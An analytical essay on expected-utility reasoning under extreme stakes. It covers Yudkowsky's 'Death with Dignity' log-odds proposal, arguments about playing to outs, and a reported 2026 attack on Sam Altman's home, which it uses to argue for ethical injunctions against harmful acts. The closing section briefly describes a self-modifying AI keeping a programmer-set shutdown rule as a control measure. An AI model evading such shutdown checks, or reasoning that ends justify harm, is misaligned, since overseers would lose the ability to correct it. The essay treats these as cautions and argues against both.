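# Yudkowsky's advice against thinking in expected utilities, and how expected-value reasoning fares when the stakes are extreme

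## Expected utility, and why one of its defenders tells people not to think in it

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. For each option, a person lists the possible outcomes, gives each one a probability and a number for how much they want it, multiplies the two and adds up the products. The theory recommends the option with the largest sum. This causes little trouble for everyday decisions, such as whether to insure a house. But when an outcome is enormous and its probability is tiny or can only be guessed, following the theory correctly can mean choosing options that almost everyone would refuse, including many people who accept the theory.

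Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. He expects that AI much more capable than people will probably kill everyone. He also wrote one of the better-known popular defences of expected utility, in which he argues that any agent that does not defeat its own purposes will act as if it were maximising expected utility. But when people have asked him what expected utility recommends with humanity's survival at stake, he has told them to stop reasoning that way.

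### The advice

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong that treated it as more or less settled that humanity would not survive AI. An imagined questioner asks why, from a cold expected-utility standpoint, it would be wrong to keep the public calm by lying about this. Yudkowsky replies, "You should never try to reason using expected utilities again." He calls it "an art not meant for you" and tells the questioner to go by intuitive feelings from now on.

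Yudkowsky's advice is for people who, when asked for the consequences of an act, list only the direct and blatant ones. They can see that trust would suffer, or that others might copy them, but they don't think of these effects as "consequences", so they leave them out of the calculation. He thinks other people notice these effects unprompted, and he doesn't object to their calculating. For those who don't, his ban covers small decisions too. The extreme stakes come from the setting, in which the questioner wants to lie because the world is ending.

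The essay was published on April Fools' Day and plays on the date. In the last exchange, the questioner asks whether it was all a joke, and Yudkowsky says of course it was, or rather a preview of what might need saying later. One could therefore doubt how seriously to take any single line, but he made much the same point seven months later without joking. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*, was writing about the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. In a comment under the post, on 17 November, he wrote that a coherent superintelligence with a good utility function would not need deontology, meaning moral rules that bind whatever the consequences, because it could derive the useful parts from decision theory.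 The problem, he said, is that a certain kind of person hears this, decides they would be cooler if they were a superintelligence, concludes that they must be good at the derivation, and throws away the rules. He admitted that he did not know how to handle this. As recently as April 2026, according to a reader's comment under *Only law can prevent extinction*, when people asked whether terrorism against AI would be worth it if it worked, he referred them to an old essay called "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". These other remarks are consistent with the 2022 sentence, though it is blunter.

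An obvious weakness of the warning is that readers have to decide for themselves whether it applies to them. In the April essay, the questioner protests that effective altruists already know not to rob banks, so the warning must be meant for somebody else. Yudkowsky answers that the people he would trust to calculate find the objections even in a new problem with different details, and that the questioner has just failed this test. In a comment on Yudkowsky's FTX post, Jan Kulveit argued that self-selection is likely to go wrong. He would be happy for philosophers like Derek Parfit or Toby Ord to reason directly from consequences, but if only the best people can safely do this, doing it becomes a sign of being one of them, and the wrong people will want to do it too.

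### Expected value, expected utility and bounds

Suppose a rescuer can either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000, with nobody saved otherwise. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, uses these numbers. The expected value of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its amount of some good, here lives:

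- Certain rescue: 1 × 1 = 1 life
- Gamble: (0.01 × 1,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 10 lives

Counted in expected lives the gamble is ten times better. It is also an option that saves nobody 99 times out of 100.

Expected utility is the same sum with each outcome weighed by its utility, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. If we write u(n) for the utility of saving n lives, the certain rescue scores u(1) and the gamble scores 0.01 × u(1,000), taking u(0) as zero. Everything now depends on the shape of u. Here are four possible shapes (the choice of formulas is only for illustration):

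| Utility of saving n lives | One life for certain | 1% chance of 1,000 lives | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 10 | Gamble |
| log₁₀(1 + n) | 0.301 | 0.030 | Certain rescue |
| n / (n + 50) | 0.0196 | 0.0095 | Certain rescue |
| n / (n + 1,000) | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | Gamble |

The utilities in the last two rows are bounded, meaning that no outcome, however good or bad, can push them past a fixed limit, which here is 1. With n/(n + 50), a 1% chance of saving any number of people is worth less than 0.01, so it can never beat the certain rescue, which is worth 0.0196. But a bound does not by itself make a rescuer cautious. The rescuer in the last row gambles, despite having the same limit, because their utility approaches it more slowly.

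People often confuse diminishing returns with a bound. The logarithm in the second row has steeply diminishing returns but no upper limit. Its rescuer turns down the gamble on 1,000 lives, but would accept the same 1% chance if the prize were raised past about 2¹⁰⁰ lives, a little over 10³⁰. If utility is unbounded above, then for any sure good and any probability greater than zero, some level of utility would make the gamble preferable. Somebody who is free to name the size of the prize can therefore talk such an agent into almost anything.

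### The argument from the long run

The most familiar reason to choose by this sum is that doing so gives better results over many choices. If the rescuer faces the same choice 500 times, taking the certain option each time saves 500 people, while gambling each time saves 5,000 on average. The chance of at least one success, which is enough to save 1,000 people, is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Gambling every time will therefore almost certainly save more people than taking the certain option, even though a single gamble looks reckless. *In extremely high stakes scenarios it's ok not to maximise*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a version with money, in which 100 rounds leave the cautious player with a better than 90% chance of $90 and the bold player with a better than 90% chance of $100,000.

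The post rejects this argument for the largest decisions. The argument relies on the central limit theorem, which concerns the sum of many independent trials, so it fails when there is only ever one bet or a handful. On this view, a person can coherently be risk-averse about their life as a whole, or about the planet.

A defender can reply that few bets are isolated. A person makes thousands of risky choices of different kinds, and the good and bad luck can average out across them even if no single choice ever comes up again. I think this is right for choices of roughly similar size, but a thousand ordinary decisions cannot average out one decision about human extinction. Repetition also makes matters worse when a bet can end everything. If the 1% event is destruction instead of rescue, the chance that anybody is still there to collect the winnings after 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is under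 1%, so the long run that was supposed to justify the policy almost certainly never happens.

People disagree about how far expected utility theory applies to choices that aren't repeated. In *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal*, an exchange of letters on a blog, one correspondent accepts expected value calculations where the utilities and consequences are clearly defined and many trials are possible. The other maintains that maximising is always best. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues in *On expected utility, part 2* that it can be right to take a single bet one will predictably lose. He adds that this makes the loss no less of a loss, and that nobody should use the theory as an excuse afterwards. An argument for taking a single bet can't rely on what would happen over many repetitions.

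### The argument from consistency

That argument is about whether a person's choices are consistent with one another. Yudkowsky presents it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a tutorial he wrote for Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations. It begins with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accept a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, here refusing to trade, would have done strictly better. He thinks a large family of theorems supports the same conclusion, that agents who avoid dominated strategies act as if they had consistent probabilities and utilities.

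The classic result in this area is older. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed four things:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
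- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability, short of certainty, at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for sure.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability and otherwise C to one that gives B with that same probability and otherwise C.

If an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The LessWrong post *Why you must maximize expected utility* draws the strong conclusion that anyone who wants to steer the future in a consistent direction must be an expected utility maximiser. It also raises the question of why anyone should want to obey the axioms.

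Many people violate independence. Arbital illustrates this with an adapted version of the Allais paradox, a famous pair of choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the first preference requires u($1m) to be greater than 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) to be greater than 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives the reverse of the first condition, so no utility function fits both preferences. The lower-stakes pair is the original pair with a coin flip in front of it, where heads means getting nothing. A trader can therefore charge a penny before the flip to switch the customer from the $1 million version to the $5 million version. If the coin comes up tails, he can charge another penny to switch it back, which leaves the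 customer with the option they started with and two cents less.

Continuity matters more for extreme stakes. It requires that some risk of human extinction, perhaps an absurdly small one, be worth taking to give somebody one extra dollar. That rules out treating extinction as infinitely worse than everything else. Many people find this repugnant when they first hear it, though they accept small risks of death for trivial reasons whenever they cross a busy road to run a minor errand. But nearly every act might change the chance of extinction by some minute amount, so a person who gave avoiding extinction absolute priority would let ordinary gains count only to break ties.

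The pizza and penny examples in Arbital support transitivity and independence, though Yudkowsky is open that they are illustrations, not proofs. They do not support continuity. A person who would not accept any risk of extinction for any ordinary benefit can still satisfy transitivity and independence, and no trader will collect a penny from them. The examples also provide little argument against someone who declines to rank two options at all. So the case for maximising expected utility is weakest at continuity, the axiom that matters most when the stakes are extreme, though philosophers have other objections and other defences.

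Even accepting all four axioms does not commit an agent to valuing outcomes in proportion to lives or money. The theorem's utility function summarizes the agent's own preferences between gambles. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so adding a million to every utility, or doubling them all, changes no choice. Suppose our rescuer is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 2% chance of saving 1,000. Then u(1) = 0.02 × u(1,000), and for this rescuer 1,000 lives count fifty times as much as one. They will turn down the 1% gamble without violating any axiom. To argue that they ought to take it, one has to add an ethical claim, for instance that each further life saved adds the same amount of value and that utility should increase in proportion to that value. Arbital calls the view that all lives have equal value utilitarianism, a different doctrine with an unfortunately similar name.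 For gambles with finitely many outcomes, the theorem also leaves open whether utility is bounded.

### A standard of choice and a method of choosing

In the arguments above, expected utility is a standard for judging which choices are right, or at least which patterns of choice are consistent. A method of choosing is the set of steps a person should follow, and the best method for meeting a standard need not mention that standard. Philosophers usually call the standard a criterion of rightness and the method a decision procedure. Ryan Carey used those terms in the discussion of Yudkowsky's FTX post. He thought the collapse didn't change the arguments for and against utilitarianism as a criterion, but did undermine direct calculation as a procedure. Another commenter, Holly Elmore, suggested that most utilitarians already held this view, and Carey agreed.

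The LessWrong post *Real-life expected utility maximization* draws a comparison with mathematics. A proof has to obey formal rules, but there are no rules for how a mathematician should think while looking for one, and hardly anybody finds proofs by applying the formal rules one after another. Arbital gives a more everyday example, in which Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, then (apart from options too big for his budget) his spending will look as if he had put a constant price on a life, since otherwise he could have saved more by moving money from one use to another. Robert may find it taboo even to think of such a price, but he can still spend consistently with one by rearranging the budget until he cannot see how to save anybody else.

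In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky also reads the theorems as requiring people to act as if they were maximising expected utility, but not to write the numbers down. This makes the standard easier to meet but also rather weak. A commenter under Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 1* pointed out that a rock meets it, since it can be said to have a consistent preference for sitting still. Consistency does not guarantee good judgement even in someone who calculates, because they can be consistent about the wrong probabilities.

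This is why a person can accept the standard and reject the method. Perfect coherence requires too much computation, as Yudkowsky concedes in the same Arbital tutorial, so any real person works with a rough sketch of the sum. The sketch will leave things out, and on his account some people reliably leave out the indirect harms. Extreme stakes make a rough sketch much more dangerous. If the gamble could save 1,000 lives, the rescuer needs to know whether the chance of success is above or below one in a thousand. With a billion lives, the threshold becomes one in a billion, and no one can intuitively tell that from one in a trillion. As the prize grows, the answer depends more on a probability that the person has more or less made up.

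An ideal agent would not have this problem, and Yudkowsky's defence of expected utility was always partly about ideal agents. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales sets out an argument, partly inspired by Yudkowsky, that we should expect advanced AI systems to behave as if they were maximising expected utility. If the theory describes agents like these, Yudkowsky can defend it and still advise people not to imitate them without contradicting himself.

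Still, the split between standard and method does not prove that the method is bad. Carlsmith accepts the same split and thinks that people use expected utility too little in practice. Yudkowsky also uses the method himself. In his tutorial, he tells readers who face the Allais choice to picture how much the first million would improve their lives, and then to ask whether the next four million would add at least a ninth as much, which amounts to an expected utility calculation. In the April 2022 essay, he supports his advice with arguments about expected consequences and says that the intuitive rule gives the same answer faster. Somebody therefore has to do the calculation to support the rule, and the people he tells to stop calculating are poorly placed to check whether he did it correctly.

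People who give up the calculation are also left with their feelings, which are known to barely respond to numbers. The thought of 100,000 deaths does not feel a hundred times worse than the thought of 1,000, and correcting for this is one of the main reasons to multiply. Whether people decide better without the calculation depends on whether, in the case at hand, the consequences it leaves out cause a larger error than their feelings' insensitivity to numbers.

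## Acting when survival looks nearly impossible

In the April 2022 essay, Yudkowsky also gave his readers something to aim for instead of expected utility. He argued that nobody had a workable way to make very capable AI safe, and that the companies building it would continue even if their own researchers warned them. People who believed him might see no point in trying to prevent humanity's extinction. Doubling the chance of survival, he wrote, would only take it from 0% to 0%. He therefore suggested that, instead of aiming for survival, they try to help humanity "die with dignity", or at least with slightly more dignity than without them.

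Yudkowsky means that people should keep trying to survive, though the phrase sounds like advice to accept death calmly. When his imagined questioner asks whether dignity means giving up a hopeless fight, he tells them not to be ridiculous, since giving up would not make survival more likely. He also considers screaming in the streets undignified, because the public would associate the danger with people who can't control themselves. He thinks humanity would die with more dignity if the managers of an AI project heard a serious warning and found plausible reasons to ignore it than if nobody had tried to produce one. He considers lying and other unethical acts undignified too, partly because he expects them to fail.

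According to a MIRI staff member, whose account Yudkowsky endorsed, only the essay's title, which announced dignity as MIRI's new strategy, and its closing exchange about April Fools' Day were jokes. The 0% loosely meant a very small number. Ladish, who replied to the essay in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, says he had heard Yudkowsky make basically all the same claims on other days of the year. Three of five MIRI researchers who had answered a survey a year earlier were less pessimistic, putting the chance of disaster at 70% or less. MIRI did not give up, and later expected to put policy and communications ahead of research.

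### Dignity as a number

Yudkowsky defines dignity as a gain in humanity's log-odds of survival. If survival has probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit. Here are two projects that do this:

- One raises survival from 0.1% to 0.2%. The odds go from 1:999 to 1:499, which is a gain of about 1.001 bits, or 0.1 percentage points.
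- The other raises survival from 50% to 66.7%. The odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a gain of 1 bit, or 16.7 percentage points.

Both projects are worth about one bit of dignity, but if a thousand planets were in each position, the first project would save one extra planet and the second about 167.

A graph of probability against log-odds is S-shaped, nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky says that he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort matters more where the curve is steep. This reasoning is about probability, since someone who cared only about bits of log-odds would have no reason to work harder for a bit at 50% than at 0.1%. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a later essay by someone who also expects the worst, likewise advises people to work more and play less when they are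 in the middle of the curve.

If there is only one probability to consider and people know it, probability and log-odds always rank plans the same way, because log-odds rise whenever probability does. But the two measures can justify different amounts of sacrifice for the same improvement. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues, arguing against giving up, thought a 1-in-100 chance of survival was obviously too high to abandon. He conceded that hard work would not be worth it if it only multiplied an almost inconceivably small chance by five. In log-odds, that fivefold increase is a gain of 2.3 bits, which is more than the gain from going from 50% to 80%.

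### Two plans that the measures rank differently

The measures can also favor different plans when people don't know how bad their situation is. Suppose somebody gives 10% credence to a hopeful model, in which humanity has a 40% chance of surviving, and 90% credence to a grim model, in which the chance is 0.1%. Plan A raises the chance from 40% to 50% if the hopeful model is true, but achieves nothing if the grim one is. Plan B raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% if the grim model is true, but achieves nothing if the hopeful one is.

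| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the model where it helps | 10% | 90% |
| Gain in probability there | 10 points | 0.1 points |
| Gain in log-odds there | 0.585 bits | 1.001 bits |
| Expected gain in probability | 1 point | 0.09 points |
| Expected gain in log-odds | 0.06 bits | 0.90 bits |

Plan A's expected gain in probability is about eleven times Plan B's, but Plan B's expected gain in log-odds is about fifteen times Plan A's. Counting survivors across 10,000 planets in this position shows which measure is right. The hopeful model is true of 1,000 planets and the grim model of 9,000. If nobody does anything, 400 planets of the first kind and 9 of the second survive, for a total of 409. The total is 509 with Plan A and 418 with Plan B, so Plan A is the better choice for anyone who wants humanity to survive. Expected utility gives the same answer, because when the only outcomes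 are survival and extinction, the plan with the higher overall probability of survival always has the higher expected utility.

The wrong answer comes from taking logarithms before averaging. If we average first, the overall chance of survival is 4.09%, which Plan A raises to 5.09% and Plan B to 4.18%. In log-odds these are gains of 0.33 bits and 0.03 bits, so Plan A is better on this measure too. Yudkowsky wrote of "humanity's log odds of survival" without saying how to combine different models. If he meant the log-odds of the overall probability, his measure always ranks plans the same way probability does. Speyer's speech *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, which quotes the essay, also warns against confusing the chance of survival within your best model with your overall chance. The first may be much lower (here, 0.1% against 4.09%), and it's easy to react emotionally to it while claiming to act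 on the second.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay found a further problem with averaging log-odds. A lottery that gives humanity either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, with equal probability, gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But the average of the two log-odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32%, so somebody who maximises average log-odds will prefer the flat 0.5%. They will also have a reason to avoid learning the lottery's result, even though the essay tells people to face reality. Before they learn it, their log-odds are those of a 0.55% chance, and learning it lowers their log-odds by 0.8 bits on average, although humanity is in no more danger than before.

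### When small gains multiply

Another reply in the same discussion defended log-odds as a short-term guide. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet will not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because losing would end the game. They do better to bet a fraction of their money to win a fraction more. Similarly, the reply argued, if the chance of survival is low and future opportunities are likely to multiply the odds instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points, it makes sense to look for ways to multiply the odds now. The long-term goal is still absolute probability, and log-odds are the guide only until the chance of survival has left the flat, low end of the curve that relates probability to log-odds.

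Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds, raising it to 50.6%. The first project seems to add a tenth of a percentage point and the last nearly seventeen, but this difference depends entirely on the order in which we count them. Removing any one of the ten would lower the final chance to 33.9%. Counting in bits gives each project equal credit, which seems fair, and someone working on the first should not conclude that they are wasting their time.

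But they can only reason like this if the other nine projects are likely to happen, and then today's chance of survival was above 0.1% all along. As another commenter pointed out, a probability should already include whatever progress people expect. If other people were certain to double the odds eight more times in the grim model, the chance of survival would be about 20%, and Plan B would raise it to about 34%. Weighting that gain by the model's 90% probability adds around 12 points to the overall chance of survival, so Plan B easily beats Plan A on expected probability. Somebody who feels that Plan B is better because it lays the groundwork for later successes may be right, but they should include those successes in the probabilities instead of averaging the logarithms. Yudkowsky himself expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, and enough bad news to outweigh them.

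### Acting as if the scheme will work

Yudkowsky proposed dignity as a goal partly to stop people from escaping into hopeful assumptions. In his essay, someone with a clever scheme for saving the world wants to act as if it will work, despite strong arguments that it can't. This person reasons that if the arguments are right, everyone dies anyway, so all of humanity's expected utility lies in the worlds where the scheme is feasible, and only those worlds are worth planning for.

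Yudkowsky's main answer is that this misdescribes how humanity might survive. He thinks that in most of the worlds where it does, people keep working within the situation they believe they are in until something turns out better than they expected, and they have the resources and sanity to use it. The lucky surprise is much less likely to be the specific one that a particular scheme requires. He adds that desperate schemes usually do harm, because they take resources from people preparing for other kinds of luck.

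Plan A only helps if an unlikely model is true, but it differs from what he is warning against because we multiplied its benefit by 10% and also looked at what happens in the other 90%. A person who assumes that the hopeful model is true does neither. Suppose a scheme depends on an assumption with a 10% chance of being true, and that without the scheme the chance of survival is 5% either way. If the assumption is true, the scheme raises that chance to 25%. If it's false, the scheme uses up people and money, and the chance falls to 2%. Weighted by probability, the scheme adds 2 points and subtracts 2.7, so it makes extinction slightly more likely. Its inventor, who assumes the hopeful case, sees only a gain of 20 points. If he dismisses the other case by saying "we're all dead anyway", he is treating a 5% chance of survival as zero.

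Yudkowsky also warns that people don't stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they decide they may as well assume it away, and they rarely keep count. Five independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true have a 1 in 3,125 chance of all being true. Yudkowsky says that if the argument were valid at all, a person could use it exactly once in their life. I don't think expected utility theory implies that limit, because it allows a plan to depend on several unlikely events if the benefit, multiplied by the probability that they all happen, is large enough.

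Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose a rescuer would give up one certain rescue for a coin flip that saves five people on heads, and five certain rescues for a coin flip that saves fifteen. Starting with one certain rescue, they can take the first flip and, if they win, take the second. They have good reason to accept this plan in advance, even though it has a 75% chance of saving nobody. Unlike people who assume away one fact after another, the rescuer knows both probabilities and counts both flips.

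Yudkowsky also argues that plans in a new and difficult field work much less often than they appear to. He guesses that a plan that seemed to him certain to work might really have a 50% chance, and that one that seems to have a 40% chance has roughly none. He offers no data for these numbers, only comparisons with rocket prototypes and computer security. Still, correcting for this optimism could change our ranking. Plan A beats Plan B only if it adds more than 0.9 points to survival in the hopeful model, so Plan B would win if Plan A's promised 10 points were twelve times too high. But we should also doubt the estimate for Plan B, since nobody can reliably tell whether a project has doubled a 0.1% chance.

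### A goal chosen for its effect on people

Log-odds add nothing to probability when we calculate correctly, but *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* treats the proposal to use them as a psychological aid. It observes that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of doing whatever gives them the best chance. They could try to change this tendency, which is ideal but very hard. They could convince themselves that something will probably work. Or they could change their goal from survival, which is all or nothing, to increasing the log-odds of survival, where they can make progress even if humanity dies in the end.

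On this reading, Yudkowsky prefers a substitute goal because it distorts decisions less than a false belief does. A person who forces themselves to believe survival is likely will also start making bad predictions about AI, since their beliefs are connected. A substitute goal can also lead to mistakes, such as choosing Plan B by averaging log-odds. But someone who made that mistake would still know the hopeful model has a 10% chance of being true, so they could notice the mistake and correct it.

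I find this the most convincing account of the proposal. It also fits a comment under Ladish's essay defending the proposal. The commenter said people can tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero, and compared this to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are. The substitute will improve people's choices if they can judge dignity better than tiny probabilities, but nobody in these discussions tested whether they can.

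Whether it motivates people is also uncertain, since the few anecdotes here are mixed. A commenter, AI_WAIFU, replied to Yudkowsky, "Fuck. That. Noise." They thought that, whatever the best action might be, trying to die with dignity amounts emotionally to giving up, and that they wouldn't fight nearly as hard for it as for a future they wanted. They expected the essay to push people towards "ineffective doomerism". Another reader reported that the essay, together with a technical report, had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem themselves. Ladish says a leading researcher told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of other people's plans had hurt their motivation.

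*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, a review from April 2025, defends dignity as a goal that people can achieve and therefore care about. It discusses an objection by a writer called TurnTrout, who says that searching for dignified plans is different from searching for plans that would get his mother out of a locked vault. The reviewer answers that this is only true of people who are bad at making dignified plans. When his wife had cancer, he did many things because he did not want to look back, if she died, and think of something that might have helped. (She survived.)

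### Playing to your outs

Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky about what to do but wants a different name for it. He finds "dying with dignity" depressing, and when he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill people ending their lives. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. They should look for their "outs", the cards they could still draw to win, and play as if one of those cards is coming. A good player can do this while knowing that they will probably lose.

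This is very close to assuming that a scheme will work, and Ladish admits the risk. He distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that have to go right in any successful plan. If survival requires several things to succeed, somebody can reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the others will succeed in time. That is correct, and such work should be judged partly by what it would achieve if the others did succeed, but the low chance of that still has to count when comparing it with different work.

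Commenters on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that card players usually know their outs, whereas people facing an unfamiliar danger do not. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. One out may be that the next few turns will go less badly than expected, in which case a generally sensible move is better than a desperate gamble. The April 2025 reviewer had a similar worry. A Magic player might bet everything on a 10% event followed by an independent 30% event, which is a complete plan with a 3% chance of winning. The reviewer suspects that such complete plans are too hard to make in reality, and that more of the useful work is things like understanding AI systems better or at least talking to governments. Ladish replied that he didn't currently know of any outs either, and was working on things that an out might require.

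Another commenter argued that a plan can be the best available out and still not be worth the suffering it causes. In a card game, any win is better than any loss, so a player should take their best out however poor it is. Outside a game, a drastic measure might be worth a lot of suffering if it improves the chance of survival by 2%, but might not be if it improves it by only 0.02%. Counting bits also hides the difference between a large gain in probability and a negligible one.

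Speyer goes further and argues that if the odds really are so low that people need logarithms to keep track of them, then telling them to work for a wonderful future itself lets a huge payoff outweigh a tiny probability. People who force themselves to be optimistic because they have nothing to lose may lose their last chance to enjoy life. But he doubts that the odds are that low once people allow for everything they don't know. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* suggests odds of 3% or 5%, without much confidence in either number, and says that such a chance is enough to keep working for, while still making time for hobbies and family.

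## Doing harm because the calculation says it will save the world

Someone who believes that humanity will probably die out, and that almost any improvement in its chances of survival is worth having, might conclude that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Some critics of people who warn about AI say that such beliefs lead to this conclusion, and an attack in April 2026 gave them an example.

According to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, Associated Press, 2026), the authorities allege that 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive at about 4 a.m. on 10 April, setting an exterior gate alight. The attack injured nobody. Less than an hour later, the authorities say, Moreno-Gama went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to court documents,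 he opposed AI and had written about "our impending extinction".

According to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), in May he pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder and carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces two federal charges. On 8 July a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. It will decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment.

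Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), another Associated Press report, quotes the head of the Future of Life Institute as saying that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate. PauseAI, a campaign group, said the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence.

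### From believing in extinction to committing a crime

The strongest version of the critics' argument uses only premises that many of these advocates accept. Those advocates think that superhuman AI may well kill all 8 billion people, and that every death matters equally. If a crime kills one person but raises humanity's chance of survival by one in a billion, it saves eight lives in expectation. The critics conclude that an advocate who maximises expected utility ought to commit the crime, and that one who refuses must have miscalculated or doesn't really believe in the danger.

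People can also make the argument without expected utility. Most people think it is permissible to use force against someone who is about to kill others. One commenter on *Only law can prevent extinction*, which Yudkowsky wrote after the attack, argued roughly this, saying that people with no other recourse can be expected to act in self-defence.

Yudkowsky accuses some critics of going further and concluding that the danger can't be real because believing in it might lead to violence. He calls this deranged, and it is a bad argument, since a true belief can have terrible implications. But the narrower claim about what believers ought to do still needs an answer, and he has given two, nearly eighteen years apart.

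### Minds that find reasons for harm

The older answer comes from a pair of essays from October 2008. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* starts with revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, but who become corrupt once they have power. Yudkowsky doesn't think they plan this. Ancestors who behaved this way had more descendants, so people may have inherited both the tendency and the sincere belief that they are acting for everyone's good. The Alignment Forum's short reference page *Ethical injunction* explains why the belief would be sincere. Corruption benefits people in power, but anyone who looks corrupt will struggle to gain power, and the easiest way to look honest is to believe that you are.

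If this is right, a person's feeling that a harmful act would be for the best is poor evidence that it would be. Yudkowsky calls this problem "running on corrupted hardware". Even people who care only about consequences then have a reason not to decide by calculating them.

The evolutionary story could explain why somebody takes money or power for the greater good and ends up keeping it. It doesn't explain as well why Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb, for which he could spend his life in prison, unless he expected people to admire him. And if he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, a principle about biased reasoning would probably not have influenced him. But according to the Alignment Forum's page, such rules also protect people from their own cleverness, especially from bad bets on rare, extreme events. A long argument that a crime will save the world can easily contain a mistake, even if nobody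 gains from the crime.

### What a 1% chance of being right is worth

Some made-up numbers show how much a person should distrust this feeling. Suppose that a seriously harmful act is for the best in 1 situation in 10,000, and that people always recognise these cases. In the other 9,999, it falsely seems to be for the best 1 time in 100. Out of a million situations, the act is right in 100 and seems right by mistake in 9,999. When it seems right, it therefore has a 100 in 10,099 chance of being right, or about 1%.

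These people are not terrible judges, since they see through 99% of the bad cases. But genuine cases are so rare that even a few mistakes swamp them:

| How often a bad act seems right | Mistakes per million situations | Chance that an act that seems right is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 50% |

A person who learns this should become much less confident, and most people would probably give up the idea. An expected-utility maximiser would go ahead even when told they were almost certainly wrong, because the possible gain is so much larger than the harm. Suppose the crime kills one person and, in the genuine cases, saves all 8 billion people. A 1% chance of saving them is worth about 79 million lives. Even if the person's judgement were worthless, leaving only the original 1 in 10,000 chance, the crime would save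 800,000 lives in expectation.

The answer changes if mistaken acts also reduce humanity's chance of survival. Suppose the act adds 10 percentage points to that chance in a genuine case, which is worth 800 million lives, and takes away 0.2 points in a mistaken one, or 16 million lives. Weighted by their probabilities, the genuine cases contribute a gain of 7.9 million lives and the mistakes a loss of 15.8 million, so the maximiser should refuse. Because there are about a hundred mistakes for every genuine case, refusing is better even if a mistake does only a little more than a hundredth as much harm as a genuine case does good.

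A crime could plausibly do harm on this scale. If humanity's survival depends on governments passing laws, or on researchers trusting people who warn them, then a crime committed in the name of survival makes both less likely. But somebody has to estimate how much less likely. In this example, the act is justified if the loss is 0.05 points but not if it is 0.2, and nobody can measure either. The estimate would also be made by the person whose judgement is in doubt, who already thinks the act is justified.

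### A rule that the calculation cannot reopen

Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule instead of a more careful calculation. The second essay, *Ethical Injunctions*, considers an AI that is rewriting its own code before its programmers have finished shaping its goals. The programmers could make it shut down if it makes a drastic decision that they have defined in advance as a probable malfunction. The AI has reason to keep this rule while it is working properly, because the rule would stop a faulty later version of itself from acting on such a decision.

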